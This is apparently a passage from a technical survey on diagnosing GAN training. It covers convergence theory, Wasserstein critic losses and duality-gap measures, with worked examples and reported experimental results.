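For larger GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove local convergence with R1, or with R2, an equivalent penalty on generated samples, if the learning rates are small enough. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from the data. It does not cover runs that start far from the equilibrium, as every real run does.

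In image experiments by Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), training without a gradient penalty quickly led to mode collapse, while the R1 penalty kept training stable even for faces at 1024-by-1024 pixels. They tested convergence itself only on two-dimensional data because they knew of no measure that could reliably detect non-convergence in high dimensions.

Researchers still use the Dirac-GAN as a test case. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) proves that the Dirac-GAN also converges locally with a different penalty, which pulls the generator towards a running average of its past parameters.

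### R3GAN and the limits of local convergence

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, applied the same analysis to a loss designed to prevent mode collapse. In this "relativistic" loss, the discriminator scores a generated sample relative to a real one, so the generator can't succeed by moving all its samples just past a single decision boundary. They prove that training on this loss alone does not always converge, but that it converges locally when either R1 or R2 is added.

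They then tested the penalties on StackedMNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common kinds. A separate classifier counted how many of these the generator produced:

| Loss | Penalties | Kinds produced, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | R1 | training diverged |
| Relativistic | R1 | training diverged |
| Standard | R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 |

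R1 alone satisfies the local convergence theorem, yet both runs that used only R1 failed early. The relativistic run still failed when R1's strength was varied from 0.1 to 100. The discriminator's slope exploded on generated samples, which R1 does not penalise. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the theorem's assumption that training starts near the equilibrium, which is very unlikely to hold early on.

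With both penalties, the standard loss also gave stable training, but the generator missed 307 of the 1,000 kinds. Training can therefore be stable even when the generator doesn't cover all the kinds, and a settled loss curve is evidence only of stability.

Their full model, R3GAN, combines the relativistic loss and both penalties with a modern network design. On 256-by-256-pixel faces it reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading older GAN. Much of the improvement came from the network design. In a shorter comparison with StyleGAN2's extra features removed, the new loss lowered the FID only from 12.46 to 11.65, while changes to the networks lowered it further to 7.05. Huang and colleagues had not tried R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text.

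### Stable points that are not equilibria

So far, training has failed to reach an equilibrium that exists. It can also settle down somewhere else. Consider a game with the value

x² + 2xy + y²/2

where one player again chooses x to minimise the value and the other chooses y to maximise it. At (0, 0) both slopes are zero. It isn't an equilibrium, because if x stays at 0 the value is y²/2, and the maximising player gains by moving in either direction.

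Gradient training nevertheless converges to this point. If y rises to 0.1, the minimising player responds by making x negative. This soon reverses the slope the maximising player follows, and y comes back down. With small steps, x and y spiral into (0, 0) and stay there. The value levels off and both gradients vanish, although one player could still gain by moving alone.

*On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, 2019) describes the general conditions for such points. Roughly, the interaction between the players must be strong enough to overcome the incentive to leave. The paper shows that three methods proposed for stabilising GANs, including one that gives the two networks different learning rates, can also converge to these points.

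*A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) examined whether real GANs end up at such points. The researchers trained GANs on a simple artificial distribution, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They took the best generator from each run and measured how its loss curved in different directions. At a minimum, the loss would curve upwards in every direction. Each generator's loss curved downwards in some directions, so the generator could have reduced its loss against a frozen discriminator. The generators still performed well, and most of the points they had reached were stable when both networks trained together, with a strong rotational component in the training dynamics around them.

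Berard and colleagues therefore question whether a GAN needs to reach a Nash equilibrium. *UCD* (2025) agrees that GANs hardly ever reach one despite their convincing results, but says this failure causes unstable training and mode collapse. Berard and colleagues can't rule that out, because they judged the image generators by Inception Score, which is a poor test of whether some kinds of sample are missing.

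### Games with no equilibrium

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves that some GANs have no equilibrium. In its example, the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation greater than 1. The generator can shift and reshape standard normal noise but cannot stretch it in any direction, so its samples are always less spread out than the data. The discriminator can be any function.

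In a one-dimensional example with σ equal to 2, the natural choice for the generator is a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The data are more spread out than this, so the discriminator's best response is to rate samples far from the centre as more likely to be real. The probability it assigns to a sample being real is 0.33 at 0, 0.69 at 2 and 0.94 at 3. Against this fixed discriminator, the generator does better by moving its whole distribution out to around 3. Once the discriminator updates, it can easily reject that cluster, and the generator has to move again.

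The theorem holds only for this kind of mismatch. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that some Wasserstein GANs have an equilibrium when the generator's samples are too spread out rather than too narrow. But in practice, generators normally can't reproduce their data exactly, so we can't assume an equilibrium exists.

They also trained three types of GAN on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000. If the two networks had been at an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its objective by training alone. In all six cases the objective fell rapidly and the images deteriorated completely, much as BigGAN's generator had collapsed against a frozen discriminator. The generators had been producing recognisable images only because the discriminators kept training against them.

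Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the discriminator may respond, within limits, to each change in the generator. This is closer to how GANs train, and in their experiments the trained networks came much nearer to satisfying it.

### Learning without a falling divergence

The examples above show the risk of assuming that training has succeeded. The parallel-lines experiment by Fedus and colleagues shows that it can also be wrong to assume training has failed because a divergence is not falling. They also consider two widely separated Gaussians, one for the data and one for the generator. The JSD between them is almost exactly log 2, and moving the generator a little closer hardly changes it. Yet they report that a GAN with the non-saturating loss can bring the two together.

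If the data and generator distributions are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 10 respectively, the optimal discriminator gives a sample at the generator's centre a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² of being real. The original loss has a slope of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ there, which is too small to be useful for training. The slope of log D at the same point is −10, a strong signal to move towards the data.

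The Jensen-Shannon divergence still explains why the discriminator's loss is near zero in this situation, and where the equilibrium lies if the generator can match the data, but it does not determine the path training takes.

Fedus and colleagues' experiments don't show that the non-saturating loss is dependable, though. In one illustration, they gave the generator more freedom than the data required and started it badly. The non-saturating GAN collapsed, and a gradient penalty stabilised it. Across 1,000 runs per setting on artificial data, the version without a penalty was the most sensitive to choices such as the learning rate. Because they knew the true distribution of this data, they could measure success accurately by calculating the generator's distance from it.

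### Which inferences are invalid

A flat loss curve does not show that the networks have reached an equilibrium. One network may still be able to improve against the other, or the two may be cycling while a smoothed average hides the oscillation. The generator may also still be learning, since a discriminator's loss can stay near zero while the generated samples move steadily towards the data. Even if training has become stable, the generator may still be missing a third of the data's variety, as it was in Huang and colleagues' run with the standard loss.

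The loss can oscillate while the networks spiral in towards an equilibrium, and even networks that circle forever can pass through states that produce good samples, so oscillation does not imply that training is failing. In the xy game and the Dirac-GAN, the updates themselves cause oscillation that persists without any randomness, so it is also wrong to dismiss oscillation as noise around an equilibrium that training has essentially reached.

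To test directly whether either network could still gain, one can freeze one and keep training the other. Farnia and Ozdaglar froze the discriminator and kept training the generator.

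## Did the Wasserstein GAN make the adversary's loss readable?

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a replacement, the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), in the same paper where they showed how poorly the JSD estimate tracked the quality of their bedroom pictures. The WGAN's adversary, which they call a critic, trains on a different loss, and in their experiments that loss did track picture quality. This is the main counterexample to the claim that an adversary's loss is useless for monitoring training.

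### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein-1 distance treats two distributions as piles of earth. It is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. A transport plan specifies how much probability goes from each point x to each point y, and the distance belongs to the cheapest plan:

W(p_data, p_g) = min over plans of E[‖x − y‖]

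In the coin example, suppose heads and tails are one unit apart and the real coin is fair. If the generator produces 90% heads, at least 0.4 of the probability has to move from heads to tails to match the real coin, so W is 0.4. If it produces 70% heads, W is 0.2.

Unlike the JSD, W still depends on how far apart the samples are when the distributions don't overlap, which is why it equals |θ| for the parallel lines. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for an ordinary neural-network generator, W changes continuously with the parameters and has a gradient almost everywhere. Neither is true of the JSD in general.

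Nobody can search through all the transport plans between two distributions of images. But W has a second, equivalent definition, called its dual form, which a neural network can approximate. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points, so its slope never exceeds 1. Then

W(p_data, p_g) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of ( E[f(real)] − E[f(generated)] )

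No such f can give a difference larger than W. f changes by at most ‖x − y‖ along each move from x to y, so for any plan, the difference between the two averages is at most the average distance that plan moves probability. The best f reaches W exactly, by the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem. In the coin example, that f scores tails 1 and heads 0. The real coin then averages 0.5 and the generator 0.1, so the difference is again 0.4.

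For parallel lines with θ above 0, the best f is minus the horizontal position. It averages 0 on the data and −θ on the generated line. As the generator approaches the data, the difference between these averages shrinks to 0, but the steepness of f stays at 1, so the generator's gradient is as large at θ = 0.001 as at θ = 1.

### The algorithm

The critic is a network that plays the part of f. Unlike a standard discriminator, it has no final sigmoid (the logistic function) to turn its raw score into a probability. One round of training runs as follows:

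1. The algorithm draws 64 real images and 64 generated ones, and adjusts the critic's weights to increase its average score on the real images minus its average score on the generated ones.
2. It then clips the weights, resetting any that lie outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearest end of that range.
3. After five such critic steps, it draws fresh noise and takes one generator step, which raises the critic's average score on generated images.

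Clipping keeps the critic's weights small, which limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. Every critic the algorithm can reach is therefore K-Lipschitz for some K that depends on the architecture and the clipping range. The best K-Lipschitz function would give K·W instead of the Wasserstein distance W.

Arjovsky and colleagues plot the difference between the critic's two averages, which is the critic's training loss with its sign reversed. As the generator's samples improve, the curve therefore falls and the critic's loss rises towards 0.

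The slope limit lets the critic train close to its best response without making the loss curve useless. The critic does not saturate as a standard discriminator does, because the highest difference it can reach depends on how far apart the samples are. Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated this by training both kinds of adversary to the optimum on two Gaussians. The discriminator became flat over most of the space, while the critic became nearly a straight line with a usable slope everywhere.

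Like the JSD estimate, however, the curve is too low if the critic is far from its optimum. Notes released with the code, reprinted by the blog Nuit Blanche (2017), describe a step that the paper left out. For the first 25 generator updates, and once every 500 after that, the program trains the critic for 100 steps instead of five. According to the notes, the curve would otherwise rise at first simply because the critic was still learning. The notes also advise users to treat a sudden big drop as a sign that the critic is no longer close to its optimum, although the drop would look like rapid progress on the plot.

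### The bedroom experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues trained three WGANs on the same bedroom photographs, from a collection called LSUN-Bedrooms:

| Generator | Critic | Estimated distance | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | Convolutional (DCGAN) | fell steadily | improved |
| Convolutional (DCGAN) | Convolutional (DCGAN) | fell quickly | improved |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | stayed constant | did not improve |

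The third run used high learning rates, and its training failed. That run matters as much as the two successes, because a curve that fell in every run would not help identify failures. The failed run was recognizable because its curve had never fallen. A flat curve alone is still ambiguous, since the curve of a successful run also levels off eventually.

Arjovsky and colleagues smoothed the plots and judged the pictures by eye, as they did for the JSD curves, and they calculated no correlation with any independent score. They report using the curve to check their experiments "repeatedly and without failure", which is encouraging, but they designed the method themselves.

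They did not offer the loss as a new way to evaluate generative models, for two reasons. The factor K is unknown and depends on the critic's architecture, so a reading of 2 from one critic may represent a larger distance than a reading of 10 from another. (Their first two runs used the same critic design, which is why they considered those curves comparable.) A real critic also has finite capacity, and the curve does not show how far the critic's estimate is from the true distance.

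Training could also become unstable at high learning rates, or when the critic's optimiser used momentum, which carries over part of each previous update. The critic's task changes whenever the generator moves, so old updates can point the wrong way. In the unstable runs, the loss blew up, the samples got worse, and the critic's steps usually pointed against its current gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues switched to RMSProp, which works better when the objective keeps changing.

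### Weight clipping and memorised digits

Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way" to limit the slope, and Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) tested its effects in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. They trained clipped critics to the optimum on simple artificial distributions, with a fixed "generator" that added noise to the real data, and the critics learned only a crude outline of the data. Such a critic could give a low distance to a generator that gets the outline right and the details wrong. In deep networks, gradients also grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer, depending on the clipping range.

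Their alternative adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

λ · E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here x̂ is a random point on the line between a real and a generated sample, and λ is 10. The penalty pulls the slope towards 1 because the best critic has a slope of 1 along the lines between samples matched by the optimal transport plan. The R1 penalty instead pulls the slope at real samples towards 0. With this version, called WGAN-GP, the loss curve on the bedroom pictures still fell and levelled off.

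Gulrajani and colleagues then trained large WGANs on only 1,000 handwritten digits and computed the estimated distance on both the training digits and held-out ones. The two estimates diverged with both clipping and the penalty. Under the penalty, the estimate gradually rose on the training digits but fell on the held-out ones. The two curves gave opposite indications of whether the generator was improving, because the critic had memorised its training digits. Once that happens, they write, "all bets are off" as to whether the loss tracks sample quality.

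### How accurate is the estimated distance?

The curve's meaning is supposed to come from the Wasserstein distance, so the obvious test is to compare a critic's estimate with the true value. For two finite sets of images, standard optimisation software can calculate the true value. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, did this for pairs of sets containing 512 images each. They trained critics for 500 steps on each pair and then recorded the estimates:

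| Images | True distance | Weight clipping | Gradient penalty | c-transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.65 | 2.03 | 4.21 | 12.64 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 24.78 | 4.00 | 11.10 | 24.77 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 43.07 | 20.93 | 28.17 | 43.06 |

Clipping leaves the scale unknown, so the clipped critic's low estimates are hard to count as errors. The gradient penalty is meant to fix the scale at 1, but its estimates ranged from a third to about two thirds of the true distance, so no single factor would correct them all. These critics had also trained only briefly, and in a longer run on CIFAR-10 the estimates from both methods were still changing after 15,000 steps.

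The c-transform in the last column doesn't use a slope limit. The network scores real images without constraint, and the method then calculates the highest scores that the dual form allows for the generated images. This requires comparing every real image in a batch with every generated one, and the results were almost exact.

When Mallasto and colleagues trained GANs on faces, the more accurate critic trained a worse generator. The c-transform tracked the distance between batches closely, but it produced blurry faces that looked like averages of many people. The gradient penalty produced the best pictures, even though it estimated that distance poorly.

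Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, trained a WGAN-GP critic for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 photographs whose true Wasserstein distance was 41.21. In a real run, the critic typically gets ten or fewer steps before the generator changes. They also divided each estimate by the steepest slope they found in the critic, to correct for any breach of the slope limit. The corrected estimates were still only about a tenth of the true distance across a range of settings. Even for points in the plane, grouped in eight clusters, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the corrected loss.

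When Stanczuk and colleagues trained a WGAN-GP on faces, the loss did not fall, although the faces got better with more training. They explain that the loss reflected how the generator was doing relative to the critic, as in a standard GAN. Their run used a larger, more modern architecture than the bedroom experiments, where the loss did track quality. So using a Wasserstein loss does not guarantee that it will track quality.

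### Why an inaccurate critic can still train a good generator

The generator uses only the critic's slope at each generated sample, which gives the direction to move that sample, and never the value of the loss. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, tested the value and the slope separately. They began with a known function whose slope is 1 almost everywhere, and moved each sample along a line on which that function changes as fast as possible. No other way of matching the original samples to the moved ones gives a shorter average distance, so the average distance moved is the true Wasserstein distance, and the function's slope is the correct slope for the critic.

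None of the ten neural methods Korotin and colleagues tried estimated the distance reliably in high dimensions. Some estimates were too high and others too low. On images, though, the gradient penalty recovered the direction of the slope well, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the correct one (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Clipping was less accurate, but its slope still pointed roughly the right way. Another method gave a reasonable distance on images, but its slope was almost unrelated to the correct one. Korotin and colleagues did not train GANs on these artificial pairs, so their results don't show how much error in the slope a generator can tolerate. But the results make it unsurprising that a WGAN can produce good pictures while its loss is far from the Wasserstein distance.

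Stanczuk and colleagues go further and argue that WGANs succeed because they estimate the Wasserstein distance badly. An accurate estimate would be a poor target for two reasons. First, it needs too many samples. In d dimensions, the error from using n samples shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so in 20 dimensions, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples. They extrapolate that for a simple 20-dimensional Gaussian, an error of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ samples. Second, with small batches, the distance can be lower for the wrong generator. A batch of one average face repeated was closer, on average, to batches of real faces than another batch of real faces was.

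The second reason is that this distance compares images pixel by pixel, so two photographs of the same person in different light count as far apart. Stanczuk and colleagues tested a related distance that needs far fewer samples, and the faces remained blurry, which suggests that the pixel comparison is a large part of the problem.

This is good evidence that accurate pixel distances make bad training targets. It is weaker evidence for the "because" in their title, since limiting the critic's slope might help for reasons unrelated to the distance, as Stanczuk and colleagues themselves think. On the eight clusters, they also improved a standard GAN by limiting its discriminator's slope.

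### When an adversary's loss is informative

The critic's estimate of the distance doesn't have to be accurate to show progress within a single run. If it were always a tenth of the true distance, the curve would still have the right shape. But the curve can mislead if that fraction changes during training. Suppose the true distance falls from 20 to 10 while the critic improves from capturing a tenth of it to capturing a fifth. The estimate is 2 at both times, so the plot shows no progress.

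The experiments point to four conditions under which the curve can be trusted as a record of progress:

- The adversary stays close to its best response. One can check this by freezing the generator at a few checkpoints and training the adversary further. If the estimate climbs a lot, the logged value was too low. If it doesn't, the adversary has little left to learn by that route, although Stanczuk and colleagues' critics remained far below the true distance after 300,000 steps.
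- The scale is fixed. Within a run, this means that the limit on the adversary's slope has to hold equally well throughout. Between runs, it also means using the same adversary architecture and the same constraint.
- The loss does not saturate, as it did for the standard DCGAN discriminator on the bedroom pictures.
- The data are fresh. In practice the curve to watch is the one for held-out examples, and a widening gap between it and the training curve is itself a warning.

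A standard GAN cannot easily meet the first and third conditions together, but the Wasserstein critic's slope limit removes the conflict. Even when all four conditions hold, the loss measures only the kind of difference that the adversary is built to detect. For an exact Wasserstein critic, that is a difference between pixels.

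## Can the duality gap measure how far training is from equilibrium?

The duality gap extends Farnia and Ozdaglar's freezing test to both networks, adding up how much each could still gain while the other stays frozen. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so in principle it provides the convergence signal that the loss curves lack. But nobody can compute it exactly for real networks. Researchers estimate it by training extra networks, and the estimate is usually too low.

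### Two possible gains in one number

Optimisation researchers had long used the duality gap to check whether a two-player problem was solved. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, adapted it to GANs. They score the game with M = V/2, half of the value function. For a generator G and a discriminator D,

gap(G, D) = max over D′ of M(G, D′) − min over G′ of M(G′, D)

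The first term is the value the discriminator could reach with its best response to the current generator. The second is the value the generator could reach with its best response to the current discriminator. The current value M(G, D) lies between them, so the gap is the sum of the two players' possible gains.

In the xy game, let both numbers range from −1 to 1 so that best responses exist. The maximising player can raise the value to |x| against a fixed x, and the minimising player can lower it to −|y| against a fixed y, so the gap is |x| + |y|. At (1, 0) the value xy is 0, as it is at the equilibrium, but the gap is 1. In the outward spiral described earlier, the value was close to 0 at steps 0, 16 and 63, while the gap was 0.50, 0.55 and 0.69.

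### Why the gap is at least as large as the JSD

If both networks have unlimited capacity, the gap can't be smaller than the JSD between the data and the generator's samples. The proof takes one term at a time:

1. The discriminator's best response is D\*, and M(G, D\*) = JSD − log 2. This is half of the identity for V(G, D\*).
2. A generator with unlimited capacity could copy the data exactly. Each sample x would then contribute ½[log D(x) + log(1 − D(x))] to M. That expression is highest when D(x) is 0.5, where it equals −log 2. So copying the data brings M to −log 2 or lower whatever the discriminator does, and the generator's best response is at least as good as copying.

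The first term minus the second is at least the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The gap is 0 when the generator matches the data and the discriminator always outputs 0.5.

The gap can also be much larger than the JSD, as the coin example shows. Real flips are again half heads and half tails:

| Generator (heads, tails) | D (heads, tails) | M at discriminator's best response | M at generator's best response | Gap | JSD |
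|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.500, 0.500) | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.500, 0.500) | −0.59 | −0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.357, 0.833) | −0.59 | −1.20 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.357, 0.833) | −0.69 | −1.20 | 0.51 | 0 |

Between the second and third rows, the generator stays the same and the discriminator moves to its best response, yet the gap grows sixfold. The new discriminator cannot improve against this generator, but a different generator could now exploit it by producing only tails. In the last row, the generator is perfect and the gap is still 0.51. A large gap therefore shows that the pair is far from equilibrium, but the samples may still be fine.

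Without the assumption of unlimited capacity, even a true duality gap of zero does not guarantee good samples. With the earlier discriminator, which has to give heads and tails the same score, the gap is 0 even for a generator that produces 90% heads.

### Estimating the gap

To estimate the gap at some point in training, Grnarova and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Copy the discriminator and train the copy to raise M against the frozen generator, for a fixed number of steps.
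2. Copy the generator and train the copy to lower M against the frozen discriminator, for the same number of steps.
3. On fresh data, compute M for the original generator with the copied discriminator, and subtract M for the copied generator with the original discriminator.

Starting from copies saves time because each network has already trained against its opponent. It also makes a negative estimate unlikely, because both copies start at the current value of M and training then shifts M in each copy's favour.

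The data have to be split into one part for training the GAN, one for training the copies and one for the final evaluation, for the same reason that supervised learning needs a test set. Gulrajani and colleagues had seen a critic memorise its 1,000 training digits, and a copied discriminator that did the same would show a gain that disappears on new images.

The copied generator often collapses onto a few kinds of sample, as the best response does in the coin game. This doesn't spoil the estimate, which uses only the value the copy reaches. In their appendix, Grnarova and colleagues check this on a GAN that had learned a ring of eight clusters. The copied generator collapsed, but the estimated gap was 0.002.

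Someone who cares only about the generator can stop after the first copy. The value of M for the generator against its worst-case discriminator is called the minimax loss. With unlimited capacity it equals JSD − log 2, so lower is better and a perfect generator scores −0.693. Arjovsky and colleagues' bedroom plots used the same quantity, but with the discriminator as it was at that point in training. Computing the minimax loss involves training the discriminator further, which reduces the shortfall. The calculation needs only samples from the generator, so it can also compare models that were not trained as GANs.

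### Clusters, digits and a late collapse

Grnarova and colleagues first trained standard GANs on points in the plane, drawn from 8 Gaussian clusters in a ring, 20 along a spiral or 25 in a grid. They chose one set of learning rates that led to success and another that made training unstable. At the end they counted the clusters that the generator covered, and how many of 2,400 generated points fell within three standard deviations of a cluster's centre:

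| Data | Training | Gap | Clusters covered | Points near a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | stable | 0.04 | 8 of 8 | 2,375 |
| Ring | unstable | 13 | 2 of 8 | 152 |
| Spiral | stable | 0.14 | 20 of 20 | 1,999 |
| Spiral | unstable | 1.22 | 1 of 20 | 1,724 |
| Grid | stable | 0.03 | 25 of 25 | 2,370 |
| Grid | unstable | 12.09 | 3 of 25 | 37 |

The gap clearly separates the good runs from the bad ones, which the losses did not, but its size is a poor guide to how bad a failure is. The unstable spiral covered the smallest share of its clusters, yet had by far the smallest gap of the three failures. M is never positive, so the first term of the gap can't exceed 0, and a gap of 13 has to come almost entirely from the second. A gap that large means the discriminator confidently misclassifies some region that a generator could move into.

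Over the course of successful runs, the minimax loss correlated more strongly with the number of clusters the samples covered (−0.93 to −0.97) than the duality gap did (−0.59 to −0.71).

Another experiment placed a ring of seven clusters on a flat surface inside three-dimensional space, a small version of the thin-surface problem that images pose. Earlier work had found that a GAN without regularisation always collapses on these data after about 50,000 steps. Without regularisation, the estimated gap fell and stayed low until step 40,000, when it started to rise. With regularisation, it quickly settled near zero. The gap also spiked occasionally, and the samples were worse at those steps, so the spikes reflected more than noise in the estimate.

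Grnarova and colleagues trained a GAN on handwritten digits until its generator collapsed, producing only one digit, and stopped changing. The duality gap levelled off, as it would at convergence, but above zero. A flat gap curve is therefore a sign of convergence only if it is also close to zero.

### Comparison with FID

On images, Grnarova and colleagues compared both measures with FID, which is also lower for better pictures. They trained four GANs on CIFAR-10 and calculated the correlations for each. Two of them used spectral normalisation, which limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling its weights:

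| GAN | Gap and FID | Minimax loss and FID |
|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating, no regularisation | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| With spectral normalisation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| With spectral normalisation and gradient penalty | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The weak correlation in the first row fits the coin table. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the generator improved while the discriminator got worse, so that one term of the gap offset the other. The minimax loss, which leaves out the discriminator's weaknesses, tracked FID well in all four cases.

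The duality gap and the minimax loss also ranked the four finished models in the same order as FID did. This is modest support, because there were only four models and the top two were nearly tied. The gap took only 27 seconds to compute and the minimax loss 7, compared with 120 for FID.

Their main advantage is on data for which no suitable pretrained network exists, as the survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) also notes. One test used a WGAN-GP that generates maps of how mass is distributed in the universe, as a substitute for slow physical simulations. Cosmologists judge such maps by the distribution of mass, the distribution of peaks and the power spectrum, which describes structure at different scales. The gap's correlations with the errors in these statistics were 0.53, 0.38 and 0.71. The minimax loss did better, at 0.66, 0.51 and 0.75, and FID did worse, at 0.40,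 0.21 and 0.34. FID's features come from a network trained on photographs, which look nothing like these maps. None of the three measures correlates strongly enough with the errors to replace the cosmologists' own statistics.

### When the search gets stuck

Sidheekh and colleagues found a flaw in how the gap is estimated. The copies start from the current weights and learn by gradient descent. If training has settled at a point where both gradients are zero, the copies' weights don't change, and the estimate is zero whether or not the point is an equilibrium.

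The earlier game with value x² + 2xy + y²/2 has such a point at (0, 0). With x and y both limited to between −1 and 1, the maximising player could raise the value from 0 to 0.5 by moving alone, so the true gap is 0.5. But the slope at that point is zero, so the copy of y does not move. If the copy starts at y = 0.01 instead, it grows by 10% per step with a step size of 0.1 and reaches the boundary after 49 steps. The copy of x, also moved to 0.01, returns to 0.

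Sidheekh and colleagues' remedy works in the same way, by adding a small random amount to every weight of each copy before training it. Near a true equilibrium, training should bring the copies back and leave the estimate near zero. Elsewhere, the change is very likely to move them to a point from which gradient descent can escape. On an artificial function, perturbing the weights raised the estimate from 0.00 to 49.2 at a false equilibrium, but only from 0.001 to 0.002 at a true one.

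On the ring and the grid, the plain estimate ended up close to zero whether runs converged, collapsed or diverged. The perturbed estimate was near zero only in runs that converged. It also distinguished convergence from divergence on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces. It added little computation. On the ring, fewer than 200 training steps per copy were enough, and a run with measurements at practical intervals took about as long as one without them.

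The estimate depends on the size of the push, which the experimenter chooses. Sidheekh and colleagues suggest roughly the standard deviation of the network's weights. When they tried many sizes on the ring, the estimate for a converged run rose gradually as the push grew, while the estimate for failed runs jumped at small sizes and then levelled off. Their image experiments used larger pushes in the diverging runs than in the converging ones, for example 0.5 against 0.01 on CIFAR-10, so some of the contrast between those runs may come from the difference in push size.

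Their results also conflict with Grnarova and colleagues' finding on collapsed digits. Grnarova and colleagues' plain estimate stayed clearly above zero, while theirs was close to zero, even though both experiments used handwritten digits and 400 steps per copy. The networks and learning rates were different. One plausible explanation is that a collapsed GAN can stop moving without its gradients being exactly zero, and the plain estimate works only if some gradient is left. In any case, a plain estimate near zero does not rule out collapse.

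### Good generators that never reach equilibrium

The opposite problem is that the gap can stay large even when the samples are good. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, trained a GAN with spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 until it produced convincing pictures, then froze the discriminator. The generator lowered its loss further, but its pictures got worse, much as in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments. A measure of distance from Nash equilibrium will always give such a GAN a poor score.

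They therefore measure the distance from Farnia and Ozdaglar's looser equilibrium, which allows the discriminator a limited response. In place of M(G′, D), the second term of the gap uses

M_λ(G′, D) = max over D̃ of [ M(G′, D̃) − λ‖D̃ − D‖² ]

The discriminator may change from D to D̃, but it pays a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The size is measured by how much the discriminator's slopes change at real samples. The result is the proximal duality gap:

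gap_λ(G, D) = max over D′ of M(G, D′) − min over G′ of M_λ(G′, D)

When λ is very large, the discriminator effectively can't respond, and the proximal gap is the same as the ordinary gap. When λ is 0, the discriminator can respond fully, so the generator's best choice is to match the data. With unlimited capacity, the second term is then always −log 2 and the proximal gap equals the JSD. In the last row of the coin table, the proximal gap with λ = 0 would be 0 instead of 0.51.

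At λ = 0, the run's own discriminator no longer affects the result. Lowering λ therefore makes the test less about whether the two networks have settled and more about whether the generator is good. Sidheekh and colleagues prove, for both the JSD and the Wasserstein distance, that the proximal gap at any λ is at least the divergence between data and samples minus κ, where κ is the smallest divergence that any generator of the chosen design could reach.

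The estimate needs a search within a search, since the discriminator has to respond again after every step of the copied generator. With λ at 0.1, 20 response steps were enough, and the cost was comparable to that of the plain gap. Smaller values need more steps, and the cost rises quickly. Sidheekh and colleagues then compared how well each gap correlated with FID during training:

| GAN | Data | Plain gap | Proximal gap |
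|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN with clipping | Handwritten digits | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| WGAN with clipping | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| WGAN with clipping | Faces | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Spectral normalisation | Handwritten digits | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Spectral normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Spectral normalisation | Faces | 0.64 | 0.93 |

The proximal gap correlated better with FID every time. The plain gap's correlation of 0.29 for spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the 0.93 that Grnarova and colleagues reported for the same kind of GAN and dataset. They used a deeper network, but it isn't clear that this explains so large a difference. A high correlation with FID in one setup is evidently weak evidence of a high correlation in another.

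Varying λ on trained WGANs gave a rough idea of how far each was from a Nash equilibrium. For the WGANs trained on CIFAR-10 and faces, the proximal gap was near zero up to a λ of about 1 and rose sharply beyond 10. For the one trained on handwritten digits, it stayed near zero until λ reached about 10,000. The digit model had come much closer to a Nash equilibrium, which may be why the plain duality gap worked well for it.

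### Critics that the generator never trains against

If only the generator matters, the worst-case discriminator doesn't have to start as a copy of the one used in training. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) trained a separate Wasserstein critic on validation data and generated samples, only for evaluation. It used the same critic architecture and clipping range for every generator so that the scores would be on a comparable scale. The scores showed that the generators were overfitting their training data.

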